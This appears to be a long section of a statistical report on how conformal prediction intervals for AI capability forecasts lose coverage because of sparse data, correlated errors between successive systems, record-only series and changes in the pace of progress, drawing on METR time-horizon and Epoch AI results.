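The invented forecaster had a complete table. Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, checked how complete a real table is, using evidence available up to 12 August. Costa chose 62 AI systems for their importance and their relevance to the link between computation and capability, so the percentages describe only this sample. Twenty-seven of the systems are closed, meaning people can use them only through a developer's service, and 35 are open-weight, meaning anyone can download them.

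Only seven systems had both an estimate of training compute (the amount of computation used to train them) and a METR 50% time horizon. A forecaster who predicts horizons from compute has at most seven errors to calibrate on, which limits guaranteed coverage to 87.5%. Using some of the systems to fit the trend lowers this limit, to 80% if three are used for fitting and four for calibration.

The seven are also a poor guide to the next system because the missing data follow a pattern. Compute estimates were missing for 19 of the 27 closed systems, including every closed 2026 release in the sample, and none of the open-weight systems had a METR horizon. The next leading closed system will probably lack a compute estimate too, and the forecaster would then be unable to use the formula.

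Costa also counted the sources of 71 quantitative events, mostly benchmark results, and found that 52 (73.2%) came from METR's time-horizon programme. To measure the concentration, Costa summed the squares of the sources' shares, which gave 0.542. The reciprocal is 1.85, so although 16 sources appear at least once, the record is about as concentrated as if it had 1.85 equal sources.

This matters little to someone forecasting METR's next figure, which will use the same methods as METR's other 52, but a lot to someone who wants an interval for what a different evaluator would find. In the second case, the unit is the evaluator, and the other 15 sources have only 19 events between them. Hierarchical conformal prediction would give METR's 52 results the same total weight as a source with a single result. The interval would still be unreliable, because the 19 events include field experiments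 and efficiency estimates, which measure something else.

Costa's remaining finding concerns changes of version. Seven systems had horizons on both version 1.0 and version 1.1 of METR's suite. Costa fitted a straight line to the logarithms,

$$\log_2 h_{1.1} = a + b\,\log_2 h_{1.0},$$

and found a slope $b$ of 1.206, with a 95% interval from 1.021 to 1.390. A slope of 1 would mean that the new version multiplies every horizon by the same factor, which leaves errors measured in doublings unchanged. With a slope of 1.206, one doubling on the old scale becomes about 1.2 doublings on the new one. Old errors are then too small by the same proportion, provided that the forecasts would have shifted in the same way as the results.

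In the earlier invented example, the 90% band extended 1.2 doublings either side of 32 hours, from 14 to 74 hours. If those errors came from version 1.0 and the next result will come from version 1.1, the band should extend 1.45 doublings either side, from about 12 to 87 hours. At the ends of Costa's interval for the slope, it would extend 1.23 or 1.67 doublings, so the correction could add as little as 0.03 doublings to each side or as much as 0.47.

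Seven systems are too few to estimate the slope reliably. Leaving out one system at a time moved the slope between 1.126 and 1.275, and Costa calculates that detecting a 10% departure from 1 would take about 31 systems measured on both versions. The fit also treats the old horizons as exact, but noise in them would usually make the estimated slope shallower than the true one.

The choice of scale can matter more than the change of version. Costa compared six systems on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and on its harder successor, MMLU-Pro. The slope was 1.312 in percentage points. In log-odds (the logarithm of the ratio of right to wrong answers), it was 0.976, with a 95% interval from 0.793 to 1.159. Errors in percentage points would need to be increased by nearly a third before being added to the new calibration set, while errors in log-odds could perhaps be added unchanged.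 But MMLU-Pro also changes the questions and the number of answer options, so a slope near 1 on one scale doesn't make the two tests interchangeable.

### How much information 52 related measurements contain

The usual way to express how much shared error costs is the effective sample size, the number of independent measurements that would give an equally precise average. For $n$ measurements, any two of which have correlation $\rho$, the earlier variance formula for evaluators with shared errors gives

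$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho} .$$

For 52 measurements and a correlation of 0.5, the effective number is $52/26.5$, or about 2. Adding more measurements hardly helps, because the effective number can never exceed $1/\rho$. With a correlation of 0.1, the effective number would be about 8.5. The 0.5 is an illustration, and the result is close to Costa's 1.85 only by coincidence, since that figure measures how unevenly the events are spread over sources.

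A small effective sample size lowers precision but doesn't by itself break the coverage guarantee. If the same error affects all 52 past results and the next one, and every pair is related in the same way, the 53 results can be exchangeable. If they are, the conformal interval has its stated coverage, even though the 52 results give little information about the size of the shared error.

The reliability of any one calibration set can suffer. Suppose nine exchangeable developers have 20 errors each, and again that each developer's errors are all the same size. Hierarchical conformal prediction gives 90% coverage for a new developer on average. But coverage given these nine is below 80% whenever all nine have errors in the lowest 80% of the distribution. The probability of that is $0.8^9$, or about 13%. With 180 independent errors, the chance of coverage below 80% would be about 1 in 10,000,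 so someone who counted errors instead of developers would be far too confident in the interval.

Coverage can vary even more when the cases are exchangeable but not independent. Suppose exactly one of ten systems has a huge forecast error, and each is equally likely to be the one. An interval built from the largest of the first nine errors covers the tenth system 90% of the time overall, but it always covers when the huge error is among the first nine and always misses otherwise.

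### Predicting the answers of systems that nobody has tested

Forecasters can also ask a language model how well another AI system will do, as one entry in the Predictive AI Evaluation Competition at NeurIPS 2026 did. Entrants estimate the probability that an AI system will answer each question of an unseen benchmark correctly, and they see up to 31 of the system's marked answers along the way.

In *How Much Do Language Models Already Know About AI Systems*, Shan, Yang and Zhao (2026) gave Claude Opus 5.5 a system's name, a few public facts and some sample questions, and asked it to estimate the system's accuracy. On 400 cases, each pairing one system with one benchmark, the typical error was 13 percentage points, about as good as an estimate from eight of the system's own marked answers. On another 277 cases, the typical error was 17 points, about as good as an estimate from four marked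 answers. In a separate comparison, three language models ordered 77 to 80% of pairs of systems correctly, compared with 64% for the assumption that the newer system is better. Nearly all of Claude's knowledge came from the system's name.

That advantage shrinks for systems released after the language model's training cutoff, the date at which its training data end. On Epoch AI's public table of scores, Claude Opus 5.5 beat the release-date rule by 16 percentage points for systems released before its cutoff and by 8 for those released after. GPT-4.1, an older model tested on other benchmarks, went from 21 points ahead of the rule to 4 points behind. A simple regression on names, providers and release dates got worse by about as much, so the newer systems are harder to order by any of these methods, and the language models' missing knowledge doesn't fully explain the decline.

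A forecaster who calibrates a language model's predictions on systems from before its cutoff will therefore probably make the interval too narrow. In a small pilot by Shan and colleagues, Claude's typical error was 30 points across 13 cases with systems released from June 2026 onwards, hardly better than the 32 points from guessing 50% every time. If errors follow a bell curve, a 90% interval based on a typical error of 13 points extends 21 points either side of the forecast, and it would contain only about 52% of results when the typical error is 30. Thirteen cases are too few to establish that figure, and they may have involved harder benchmarks as well as newer systems.

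Calibrating only on systems released after the cutoff would remove this mismatch but leave fewer past cases. Epoch AI's table listed 44 such systems in late November, many of them from the same few developers. For these newer systems, published scores on other benchmarks worked best, putting 83% of pairs in the right order, so it is probably worth waiting for a new system's first few results.

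## Dependence between successive AI systems

Even if AI progressed at a steady rate, a forecaster who was wrong about one AI system could easily be wrong in the same direction about the next. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Time Series Forecasting* (Stocker, Małgorzewicz and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes this dependence from distribution shift. Dependence means that earlier results help predict the next one, while distribution shift means that the probabilities of different results change over time, as they do when scores follow a trend or the growth rate changes.

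A trend can make results look dependent when they aren't. Suppose two benchmark scores both rise by 10 points a year for five years, and each also moves up or down by 1 point at random every year. The correlation between the scores is about 0.995, but the variations left after subtracting the trend are unrelated. Epoch AI warns that this effect raises correlations between benchmarks with few results spread over many years, since systems released years apart differ on almost any task. For a prediction interval, the correlation between successive forecast errors is what matters.

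### Why errors carry over from one system to the next

Developers often build several AI systems on the same pretrained network, and these systems make similar mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often two systems chose the same wrong answer on multiple-choice questions that both got wrong. Across 71 systems, they did so 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. The rate was 97% for Meta's Llama 3.1 70B and a Llama 3.2 vision system that appears to be based on it.

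In a larger group of 349 systems, sharing a base architecture raised agreement by 7.6 percentage points and sharing a developer raised it by 6.6, after controlling for accuracy and other features. In the group of 71, sharing a developer added only 2.2 points. Public information about a system's origins can be incomplete. Google's Text Unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X V3 gave the same wrong answer 99.9% of the time, although Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated link between them.

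Training on another system's outputs would also make the systems' errors more correlated, but the evidence for this is less direct. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) reports that more capable systems make more similar mistakes, even after an adjustment for accuracy. Question difficulty explains little of this trend, which is stronger among systems trained to follow instructions. Such training often uses text written by other AI systems, so learning from their outputs is a plausible cause, but so is training on the same human data.

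Some mistakes are shared across the whole field. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) examined 160 questions that all 37 systems in its sample got wrong. If the systems had guessed at random, about 23% of them would have chosen the most popular wrong answer. On seven questions, at least 36 of the 37 chose the same wrong answer. The answer key may be wrong on a few of these questions. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), systems from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google forecast the answers to 568 yes-or-no questions, and their errors were correlated at 0.74 to 0.82. The paper suggests overlapping training data, similar training from human feedback and similar architectures as causes.

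Successive systems from one developer may also share strengths and weaknesses. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* finds one large component in benchmark scores, general capability, and a much smaller one named after Anthropic's Claude systems. The smaller component is associated with good results on autonomous tasks and poor results on vision and mathematics. It is only borderline significant in a comparison with random data, but if it is real, a forecaster who overestimates one Claude system's vision score will probably overestimate the next one's too.

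Developers also work towards the same benchmarks. According to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), scores on SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming tasks, became standard in announcements of leading systems, and contamination is a growing problem. OpenAI audited the 27.6% of tasks that AI systems often failed and found that at least 59.4% of them, or at least 16% of the whole benchmark, had flawed tests that rejected correct solutions. It recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement, but later estimated that about 30% of that benchmark's tasks are broken too.

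A flaw that lowers every score equally does little harm to forecasts of the reported score. It matters more as systems approach the highest score the tests allow. Forecasts that keep extending the old trend will then be too high several times in a row.

Most of this evidence concerns mistakes made by AI systems, whereas an interval depends on errors in the forecasts of their scores. Mistakes that successive systems share can lead to repeated forecast errors. If a forecaster predicts 70% for a system that scores 64%, a successor that fails mostly the same questions will also score below 70%. The forecast will then be too high again unless the forecaster has lowered it.

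Adjusting each forecast for the previous error can remove much of the dependence. Suppose each error is 0.8 times the last one plus an independent shock. Adding 0.8 times the last error to the next forecast leaves only the shock, which reduces the standard deviation of the errors by 40%. But the forecaster has to estimate the 0.8, and with 20 past errors the estimate has a standard error of about 0.13.

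### The coverage theorem for time series

Errors that depend on each other in this way aren't exchangeable, so the forecaster has to rely on the weaker result that Qu and colleagues prove for stationary series. If the data are also ergodic, and the statistical models' estimates and weights settle down as data accumulate, then

$$P(\text{the interval contains } y_{n+1}) \to 1-\alpha \quad \text{as } n \to \infty .$$

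Ergodicity is the requirement that one long run represent the whole process. Suppose a coin toss decides whether all later errors will be small or large. The series is stationary, but any one run shows only small errors or only large ones. The proof requires ergodicity so that the share of past errors below any given size approaches the true probability. AI has only one history, so nobody can test for ergodicity by comparing several.

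The estimates and weights have to approach fixed values, though not necessarily the right ones. Equal weights meet this condition automatically. Akaike weights may not, because when two statistical models are equally good, chance can keep shifting weight between them however long the series gets. Qu and colleagues give an alternative condition, under which only the combined forecast has to converge. If two models make nearly identical predictions, the way weight is divided between them hardly affects the combined forecast.

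The theorem also requires some smoothness in the distribution of errors. If 90% of errors are below 2 points and the rest are above 10, the 90% cut-off could lie anywhere from 2 to 10. One or two unusual errors in the calibration set could then make the interval five times as wide.

The theorem describes a limit but doesn't give the rate of convergence. Some number of cases is enough to get within any given tolerance of that limit, but that number could be 50 or 50,000. Qu and colleagues' simulations start at 100 observations. A forecaster who has 20 releases and uses half for fitting has only ten errors left for calibration. If each error is 0.8 times the previous one plus a random shock, those ten errors give as much information about the average error as 1.8 independent errors would.

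### The switch coefficient

In *Predictive inference for time series*, Barber and Pananjady (2025) calculate how much dependence can reduce coverage for a given number of cases. They start from the rank argument, which works when any past error could be swapped with the next one without changing the errors' joint distribution. In a time series, swapping separates an error from its neighbours, and the switch coefficient measures how much this changes the distribution.

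Take nine calibration errors and the next error, $R_{10}$. To see whether $R_3$ could stand in for $R_{10}$, with a gap of five, compare these two lists:

$$(R_1, R_2, R_8, R_9, R_{10}) \quad\text{and}\quad (R_9, R_{10}, R_1, R_2, R_3) .$$

Each list joins two consecutive errors to three consecutive errors and omits the five between them. One list ends with the next error and the other with the third past error. If the series is stationary and no error influences those more than five steps later, the two lists have the same joint distribution.

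In general, with $m$ calibration errors, a gap of $\tau$ and $k$ between 1 and $m-\tau$, the lists are

$$A_{k,\tau} = (R_1,\dots,R_{m+1-\tau-k},\,R_{m+2-k},\dots,R_{m+1}),$$
$$B_{k,\tau} = (R_{k+\tau+1},\dots,R_{m+1},\,R_1,\dots,R_k).$$

For larger $k$, both lists are simply runs of $m+1-\tau$ consecutive errors, one ending at $R_{m+1}$ and the other at $R_k$. The switch coefficient and its average are

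$$\Psi_{k,\tau} = d_{\mathrm{TV}}(A_{k,\tau}, B_{k,\tau}), \qquad \bar\Psi_\tau = \frac{1}{m+1}\sum_{k=1}^{m+1}\Psi_{k,\tau} .$$

Here $d_{\mathrm{TV}}$ is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions assign to any one event. It is 0 for identical distributions and at most 1. If the errors are exchangeable, every switch coefficient is zero.

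When the forecasting rule was fixed independently of the calibration data, which Barber and Pananjady call the pretrained case, coverage is at least

$$1-\alpha-\min_{\tau}\left\{\frac{\tau}{m+1}+\bar\Psi_\tau\right\} .$$

The term $\tau/(m+1)$ arises because leaving out $\tau$ errors can change a rank by at most $\tau$ places out of $m+1$. The other term is the dependence that remains across the resulting gap. A wider gap increases the first term but usually reduces the second, and the bound uses the gap that makes it tightest. Errors are left out only in the proof, so the forecaster still calibrates on all of them.

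In split conformal prediction, the forecaster fits the rule on the cases just before the calibration set. The rule may therefore predict the earliest calibration cases unusually well. To allow for this, the proof also sets aside the first $\tau_*$ calibration errors, and coverage is at least

$$1-\alpha-\min_{\tau,\tau_*}\left\{\frac{\tau+\alpha\tau_*}{m-\tau_*+1}+\bar\Psi_\tau^{(\tau_*)}\right\},$$

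where $\bar\Psi_\tau^{(\tau_*)}$ is the average switch coefficient without those errors. Suppose the data are stationary, the rule uses only the current case's facts, and dependence stops completely after two cases. With 19 calibration cases, a 90% interval can lose at most 10 points of coverage in the pretrained case and 12.2 in the split case. With 199 cases, the figures are 1 and 1.1 points.

### How the loss depends on the length of the series

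Barber and Pananjady illustrate the pattern with a moving average. The noise in each observation is the sum of the latest random shock and the $t$ shocks before it, so neighbouring observations share most of their noise and observations more than $t$ steps apart share none. They gave the forecaster the true relationship between the known facts and the outcome, so its errors consisted only of this noise. They then averaged coverage over a million trials for each setting. With $t = 0$, the 90% intervals had 90% coverage. For larger $t$, the loss of coverage appeared to be proportional to $t/n$, where $n$ is the number of calibration cases.

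The bound has the same form, because the switch coefficients are zero once the gap reaches $t$. This gives the following guaranteed coverage for a 90% interval in the pretrained case:

| Length of dependence, $t$ | 19 cases | 99 cases | 999 cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| 1 | 85% | 89% | 89.9% |
| 3 | 75% | 87% | 89.7% |
| 10 | 40% | 80% | 89.0% |

Dependence over three releases would hardly affect coverage with 999 past errors, but it could lower coverage by as much as 15 percentage points with 19. These figures are worst-case bounds, and Barber and Pananjady show that the bounds can't be made much tighter. For a 90% interval, they construct stationary series whose coverage falls by at least 22.5% of the loss that the mixing version of their bound allows. If the bound allows a loss of 10 points, for example, the actual loss can be 2.25 points. Dependence can also make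 coverage too high, and they prove a similar bound on the excess.

Correlation between successive errors can seriously reduce coverage in a short series. Suppose errors are normally distributed, each is a fraction of the previous one plus an independent shock, and the forecaster uses the largest of the last nine signed errors as an upper limit for the next. If the errors are independent, the next one exceeds the limit 10% of the time. As the correlation between successive errors approaches 1, this rises to $\binom{18}{9}/4^9$, or 18.5%.

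*Split Conformal Prediction for Dependent Data* (Oliveira, Orenstein and colleagues, 2022) gave an earlier bound on the loss of coverage, which shrinks more slowly as the number of cases grows. It applies to stationary series that are β-mixing, meaning that stretches of the series become nearly independent as the gap between them grows. The bound is roughly proportional to $\sqrt{t/n}$, where $t$ is now the time the series takes to become nearly independent of its past, compared with Barber and Pananjady's $t/n$. Cutting the bound to a tenth takes 100 times as many cases under the square-root rate and ten times as many under the faster one. For $t = 2$ and $n = 200$, ignoring constants and logarithms, the bound is 10 percentage points under the square-root rate and 1 under the faster one.

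In tests by Oliveira and colleagues, coverage fell much less than their bound allows. They simulated series in which each value was a fixed fraction of the previous one plus a shock. Coverage of 90% intervals stayed above 89% for fractions up to 0.99, then fell to 81% at 0.999 and 77% at 0.9999. These results are encouraging for long series, but they depend partly on the forecaster, which used the previous 11 values and could therefore account for much of the dependence. A related test used 15,000 calibration cases, far more than there will be for successive AI systems.

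Forecasting from earlier results can also make the errors dependent, even when the results are independent. If each forecast uses the last three results, neighbouring forecasts share two of them. With 20 independent results, this rule produces 17 calibration errors, and Barber and Pananjady's coverage guarantee for a 90% interval falls to 73.3%.

Long-range forecasts also add dependence. Errors in forecasts made $h$ steps ahead often remain correlated for $h-1$ steps (Sabashvili, 2026, *Conformal Prediction Algorithms for Time Series Forecasting*). Suppose that every quarter a group forecasts the best benchmark score one year ahead. An unexpected breakthrough falls within the period covered by four successive forecasts and can make all four too low. Five years of quarterly forecasts therefore produce about 20 errors, but those errors reflect only five separate years of surprises.

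### Why misses come in clusters

Dependent errors can also make an interval with the right long-run coverage miss several times in a row, as in the earlier autoregressive example. If errors follow a bell curve and neighbouring errors have a correlation of 0.8, then after one 90% interval misses, the next also misses 49.5% of the time.

After a hit, the probability of a miss is about 5.6%. Overall coverage is still 90%, but the misses come in runs. These runs last two forecasts on average, and a new one begins about once every 20 forecasts. With independent errors, runs would average 1.1 misses and begin about once every 11 forecasts. The correlation of 0.8 is illustrative and was not estimated from AI data.

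When misses cluster, a good record is less informative. A forecaster with 90% coverage gets through ten forecasts without a miss 35% of the time if its errors are independent. If successive errors have a correlation of 0.8, the figure is about 54%, assuming the chance of a miss depends only on whether the previous forecast missed. Ten hits in a row may therefore mean only that the forecaster hasn't yet reached a run of misses.

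Misses can cluster even when the direction of the next error is unpredictable. Stocker and colleagues give the example of share prices, where calm and turbulent days each tend to come in runs. An interval calibrated in a calm period will be too narrow in a turbulent one, even if the forecasts at its centre are right on average. Adding a fraction of the last error to the forecast doesn't help in this case, because the last error predicts the size of the next one but not its sign.

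The order of the misses can matter as much as their number to someone using the intervals to plan safety measures. Planners have time to respond to each of two misses that are ten releases apart, but if two successive misses are in the same direction, the second system may exceed the planned limit before anyone has revised it.

### Records and forecast errors

Many charts of AI progress show only the best system so far. Such a series can't be exchangeable, whatever the underlying rate of progress. If 21 scores are exchangeable and no two are equal, the last is the highest with probability 1/21, or about 4.8%, and all 21 are in increasing order with probability 1/21!, or about 1 in 51 billion billion. In a list of successive records, both are always true.

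The conformal procedure fails when applied to record scores themselves. With 20 past records, the 95% upper limit for the next one is the highest score so far. If the scores were exchangeable, the next one would fall within this limit 95% of the time. But each new record exceeds the previous one by definition, so the limit's actual coverage is zero.

Record scores can rise without any progress in capability. If 21 equally capable systems take a noisy test and their results come out one at a time, an average of 3.6 of them will set a new record, counting the first. A plot of only those systems' scores will never fall.

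Forecasters should calibrate on errors instead of raw scores. Suppose someone predicts that each new record will double the previous time horizon, and the actual increases are 0.8, 1.3, 0.9 and 1.1 doublings. The horizons rise every time, but the errors are −0.2, 0.3, −0.1 and 0.1 doublings and show no obvious trend. If the errors are exchangeable, the usual coverage guarantee applies to them.

Selection can still distort the forecast errors. A new record has to beat the old one, so a forecast of one doubling can be too high by less than one doubling but too low by any amount. This asymmetry alone doesn't break the coverage guarantee, but a change in the number of competing systems can. Suppose every system has a true ability of 60 points and a measurement error with a standard deviation of 4. The best of five systems scores 64.7 on average, and the best of 20 scores 67.5. Forecasts calibrated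 when five systems competed each year would be 2.8 points too low on average once 20 competed, even though no system had become more capable.

A lucky record score also makes the next record harder to set, and if the forecaster counts only releases that set a record, the calibration set omits all the others. The forecaster can keep those failures in by deciding in advance which cases will count, such as every major release from a named developer or the best published score at the end of each quarter. However, the same system may hold the best score for several quarters in a row, which is another source of dependence.

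## Trends and breaks between generations of AI systems

Conformal prediction still works when AI capability follows a steady trend. Suppose a forecaster predicts each new system's time horizon by adding 0.5 doublings to the previous system's. The true growth varies independently from system to system around an average of 0.8 doublings, so the forecasts are 0.3 doublings too low on average. Because this bias is the same every time, the errors are still exchangeable, and the interval is wide enough to allow for the bias.

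If the average growth then rises to 1.5 doublings, the same rule forecasts one doubling too low, but the calibration set contains only errors from when the rule was 0.3 doublings too low. The interval therefore stays as narrow as before and misses the actual outcome more often than its stated coverage implies.

This forecaster starts again from the latest result each time, which keeps errors from building up. A line fitted to the data in 2023 and never updated would be further off every year if its slope were slightly wrong, even if the pace of progress stayed the same.

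### Evidence that the pace has changed

For *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), Epoch AI fitted eight curves to each of four measures: its capability index, the logarithm of METR's 50% horizon, an index built from mathematics benchmarks, and another built from WeirdML V2, a coding test that allows five attempts and no external tools. The curves ranged from a straight line to a hyperbola that reaches infinity at a finite date. Epoch AI fitted each curve to the early data, measured how well it predicted later results (mainly those of the next six months), then added one observation and repeated both steps.

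On the first three measures, two straight lines predicted best, one for reasoning systems (which write out intermediate steps before answering) and one for all the others. Reasoning systems began with a jump and then improved two to three times as fast as the others. On WeirdML, a single straight line predicted best.

The acceleration appeared under four ways of preparing the data, including one that corrects for how frequent releases can look like fast progress. But several other accelerating curves predicted nearly as well, so Epoch AI couldn't estimate the growth rate precisely. WeirdML may be a real exception, or its record may be too short to show a break, since it covers only about a year before reasoning systems appeared.

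The three measures that accelerated mostly concern programming and mathematics, where a program can check the answers and developers can use those checks in training. Progress elsewhere may be slower. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked AI systems to design new evaluations, and its staff judged none of the evaluations useful. Forecast errors may therefore have jumped for coding scores but not for other kinds of work.

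Ho and colleagues looked for a single break in their capability scores and found one in April 2024. Before it, the best systems improved by 0.352 units a year, and afterwards by 0.689, which is 1.95 times as fast. The break came several months before the first reasoning systems, so those systems may not fully explain it. The method also detected an acceleration 38% of the time, on average, in simulated data that had none. If a forecaster thinks there is a 20% chance that progress has recently doubled in pace, a detection would raise that chance only to about 40%, even if the method never missed a real acceleration.

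METR's doubling times depend heavily on the starting date. In January, METR (2026) released version 1.1 of its task suite and compared the two versions. The brackets show 95% intervals where METR gave them:

| Systems included | Doubling time, version 1.0 | Doubling time, version 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days (162 to 223) | 196 days, using old figures for the three earliest systems |
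| Since 2023 | 165 days (129 to 211) | 131 days (107 to 161) |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) puts METR's doubling time at about 3.6 months, down from about 7 months in the original estimate of March 2025. The new figure is about 110 days, longer than the 89 days in the table. The two figures come from different suites and aren't strictly comparable, but they suggest that most of the change from 7 months had already happened by January, and they don't show a further speed-up during 2026.

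Other evidence, from one company, points to a second break. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) found that Anthropic's AI systems have improved about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the preceding year and a half, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times, according to Mowshowitz's summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026). That range includes both a modest change and a dramatic one. Readers also can't check most of the reasoning, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

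### What a change of pace does to coverage

Suppose a forecaster assumes a doubling time of 7 months when the true one is 3.6. After $t$ months, the forecast is too low by

$$\frac{t}{3.6} - \frac{t}{7} \approx 0.135\,t$$

doublings. After a year, that is 1.62 doublings, or a factor of 3.1. If the horizon starts at 4 hours, the forecast for a year later is 13 hours and the result is 40. The band from the earlier invented example, 1.2 doublings either side, runs from 5.7 to 30 hours and misses. Even if both trends are perfectly smooth, the result leaves the band after about 9 months.

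With noise, coverage falls sooner but more gradually. The figures below assume that errors follow a bell curve, that they were centred on zero before the change, and that 90% of them were then within 1.2 doublings:

| Months ahead | Forecast too low by, in doublings | As a factor | Actual coverage of the 90% band |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.0 | 90% |
| 3 | 0.40 | 1.3 | 85% |
| 6 | 0.81 | 1.8 | 70% |
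| 9 | 1.21 | 2.3 | 49% |
| 12 | 1.62 | 3.1 | 28% |

The larger the new bias is compared with the standard deviation of the old errors, the further coverage falls. A bias of half a standard deviation lowers 90% coverage to 86%, one standard deviation lowers it to 74%, and two lower it to 36%.

When the pace of progress changes, averaging more forecasters lowers coverage further if they all assume the old pace. Suppose each forecaster's own error has a standard deviation of 1 doubling, these errors are independent, and the change makes every forecast 0.5 doublings too low. Coverage is then 86% for a single forecaster. Averaging four forecasters halves the standard deviation of the past errors, so the band is half as wide and the same bias cuts coverage to 74%. With sixteen forecasters, coverage is 36%. The sixteen-person average is still the most accurate forecast, but its band is narrow because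 it is based on errors from a period when the forecasters' mistakes cancelled out.

Forecasters revise in the same direction when the pace of AI progress surprises them. After METR's assessment of Anthropic, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, called the acceleration due to AI "very unexpected". In August, the most bullish of them had given a 50% chance that AI systems would be able to replace a company's human researchers before 2029. By November, all of them thought this would probably happen in 2027, barring a deliberate slowdown. Nobody can score these forecasts yet, but an average of the earlier ones would have needed the same correction as the individual forecasts.

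The problem also takes longer to detect in long-range forecasts. The error of a one-year forecast made on the day the pace changes can't be measured until a year later. Until then, all the one-year forecasts that can be checked were made before the change, and most of their errors reflect at most a few months of the new pace. The problem shows up sooner in forecasts of the next release, and their errors are smaller. At these two doubling times, a release 2.5 months ahead would exceed the forecast by only about a third of a doubling.

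### A bound for any kind of change

Barber, Candès and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability*, prove a limit on how much coverage an interval can lose. It holds for any joint distribution of the past cases and the next one, so it requires neither stationarity nor independence. With $m$ calibration cases, the probability that the interval contains the target is at least

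$$1-\alpha-\sum_{i=1}^{m}\tilde w_i\, d_{\mathrm{TV}}(Z, Z^i), \qquad \tilde w_i=\frac{w_i}{w_1+\dots+w_m+1} .$$

As before, $\alpha$ is the miscoverage level and $d_{\mathrm{TV}}$ is the total variation distance. $Z = (Z_1,\dots,Z_{m+1})$ is the full sequence of cases, each made up of the known facts and the outcome, and the last case is the one to predict. $Z^i$ is the same sequence with case $i$ and the last case swapped.

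The forecaster gives each past case $i$ a weight $w_i$ between 0 and 1, with higher weights for cases they trust more as stand-ins for the next one. They have to fix the weights without looking at the data. Dividing $w_i$ by the sum of the weights plus one gives $\tilde w_i$, where the one is the weight of the next case, whose error is unknown. Ordinary split conformal prediction sets every $w_i$ to 1, so each of the $m$ past cases has $\tilde w_i = 1/(m+1)$.

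If the cases are exchangeable, every distance is zero and the usual guarantee returns. Otherwise, each past case lowers the guaranteed coverage in proportion to its weight and to the distance its swap produces. Barber and colleagues also prove a tighter version that compares only the forecast errors before and after the swap. Under this version, a trend in the raw scores does not lower the guaranteed coverage if the forecasts follow it.

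For independent errors, the distance for case $i$ is at most $2d_i - d_i^2$, where $d_i$ is the total variation distance between the distributions of that error and the next one. Suppose the calibration set is large, the old errors follow a normal distribution centred on zero, and the next error has a bias of one standard deviation. For absolute errors, $d_i$ is then about 0.21, so the bound guarantees coverage of 53%, while actual coverage is 74%. With a bias of two standard deviations, the bound guarantees 9%, while actual coverage is 36%. The bound is valid but pessimistic, and it is almost uninformative for changes as large as the one in METR's doubling time.

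The loss of coverage also can't be calculated from past data, because it depends on the distribution of the next error. Barber and colleagues note that coverage falls if errors are becoming more variable and rises if they are becoming less variable, and that nobody can tell which to expect without further assumptions. Setting every weight to zero removes the loss but makes the interval infinite.

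No method can guarantee useful intervals under unrestricted change. Suppose a procedure had 90% coverage however the next result related to the past. If the next horizon were exactly $y$ hours regardless of what came before, the interval would have to contain $y$ at least 90% of the time. The interval is computed from past data, which are the same whatever $y$ is, so it must contain each possible $y$ at least 90% of the time, including 10,000 hours and 10 million. Its upper end must therefore be infinite at least 90% of the time. By the same argument, intervals for a benchmark scored from 0 to 100% would have to be at least 90 points wide on average.

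A forecaster who wants a finite interval has to assume a limit on how much the trend can change. In the 4-hour example, someone might assume that the doubling time will stay between 3.5 and 7 months. Over a year, the faster pace adds at most 1.71 doublings to the forecast of 13 hours. Extending the upper end of the band by that amount gives an interval from 5.7 to about 99 hours, which has at least 90% coverage if the assumption is true and the noise around the trend hasn't changed. The result of 40 hours falls inside this interval. But the 3.5-month limit comes from judgement, and it raises the upper end of the interval more than the past errors do.

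### How some published forecasts turned out

The two-step forecast from release dates to Elo ratings to benchmark scores is a useful test because Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) published both a backtest and predictions. They divided 38 AI systems into four groups by release date, fitted each method to the first group and predicted the second, then fitted it to the first two and predicted the third, and so on. For the best systems of their time, this two-step method had a typical error of 9.5 percentage points, compared with 12.5 for predicting scores directly from release dates. Replacing Elo ratings with a summary of results on several benchmarks gave the lowest error, 8.2 points, but they didn't choose that method because too few of the leading systems had those results.

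Pimpale and colleagues then predicted scores for January 2026 on SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming tasks. They forecast 54% for systems in a simple scaffold and 87% for systems in the best published scaffolds. The forecasts differ widely because scores depend heavily on the scaffold. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored about 33% in their simple scaffold and 62.2% in the best public one. They warned that the forecasts might be too low because they didn't allow for systems that use more computation while answering.

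The higher forecast, 87%, was about 6 points too high, which is less than the typical error in the backtest. OpenAI's audit in early 2026 gave the best score as 80.9%, up from 74.9% six months before. A commenter in *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) had put the best score at 75% in August 2025, ten points below what *AI 2027*, a published scenario of rapid progress, gave for the end of that month. If the backtest errors followed a bell curve, a 90% interval would have run from about 71% to 100% and contained the actual score. One success with such a wide interval is weak evidence, and the backtest used different benchmarks, mostly of knowledge and reasoning. The forecast of 54% is harder to check, because published scores usually come from stronger scaffolds.

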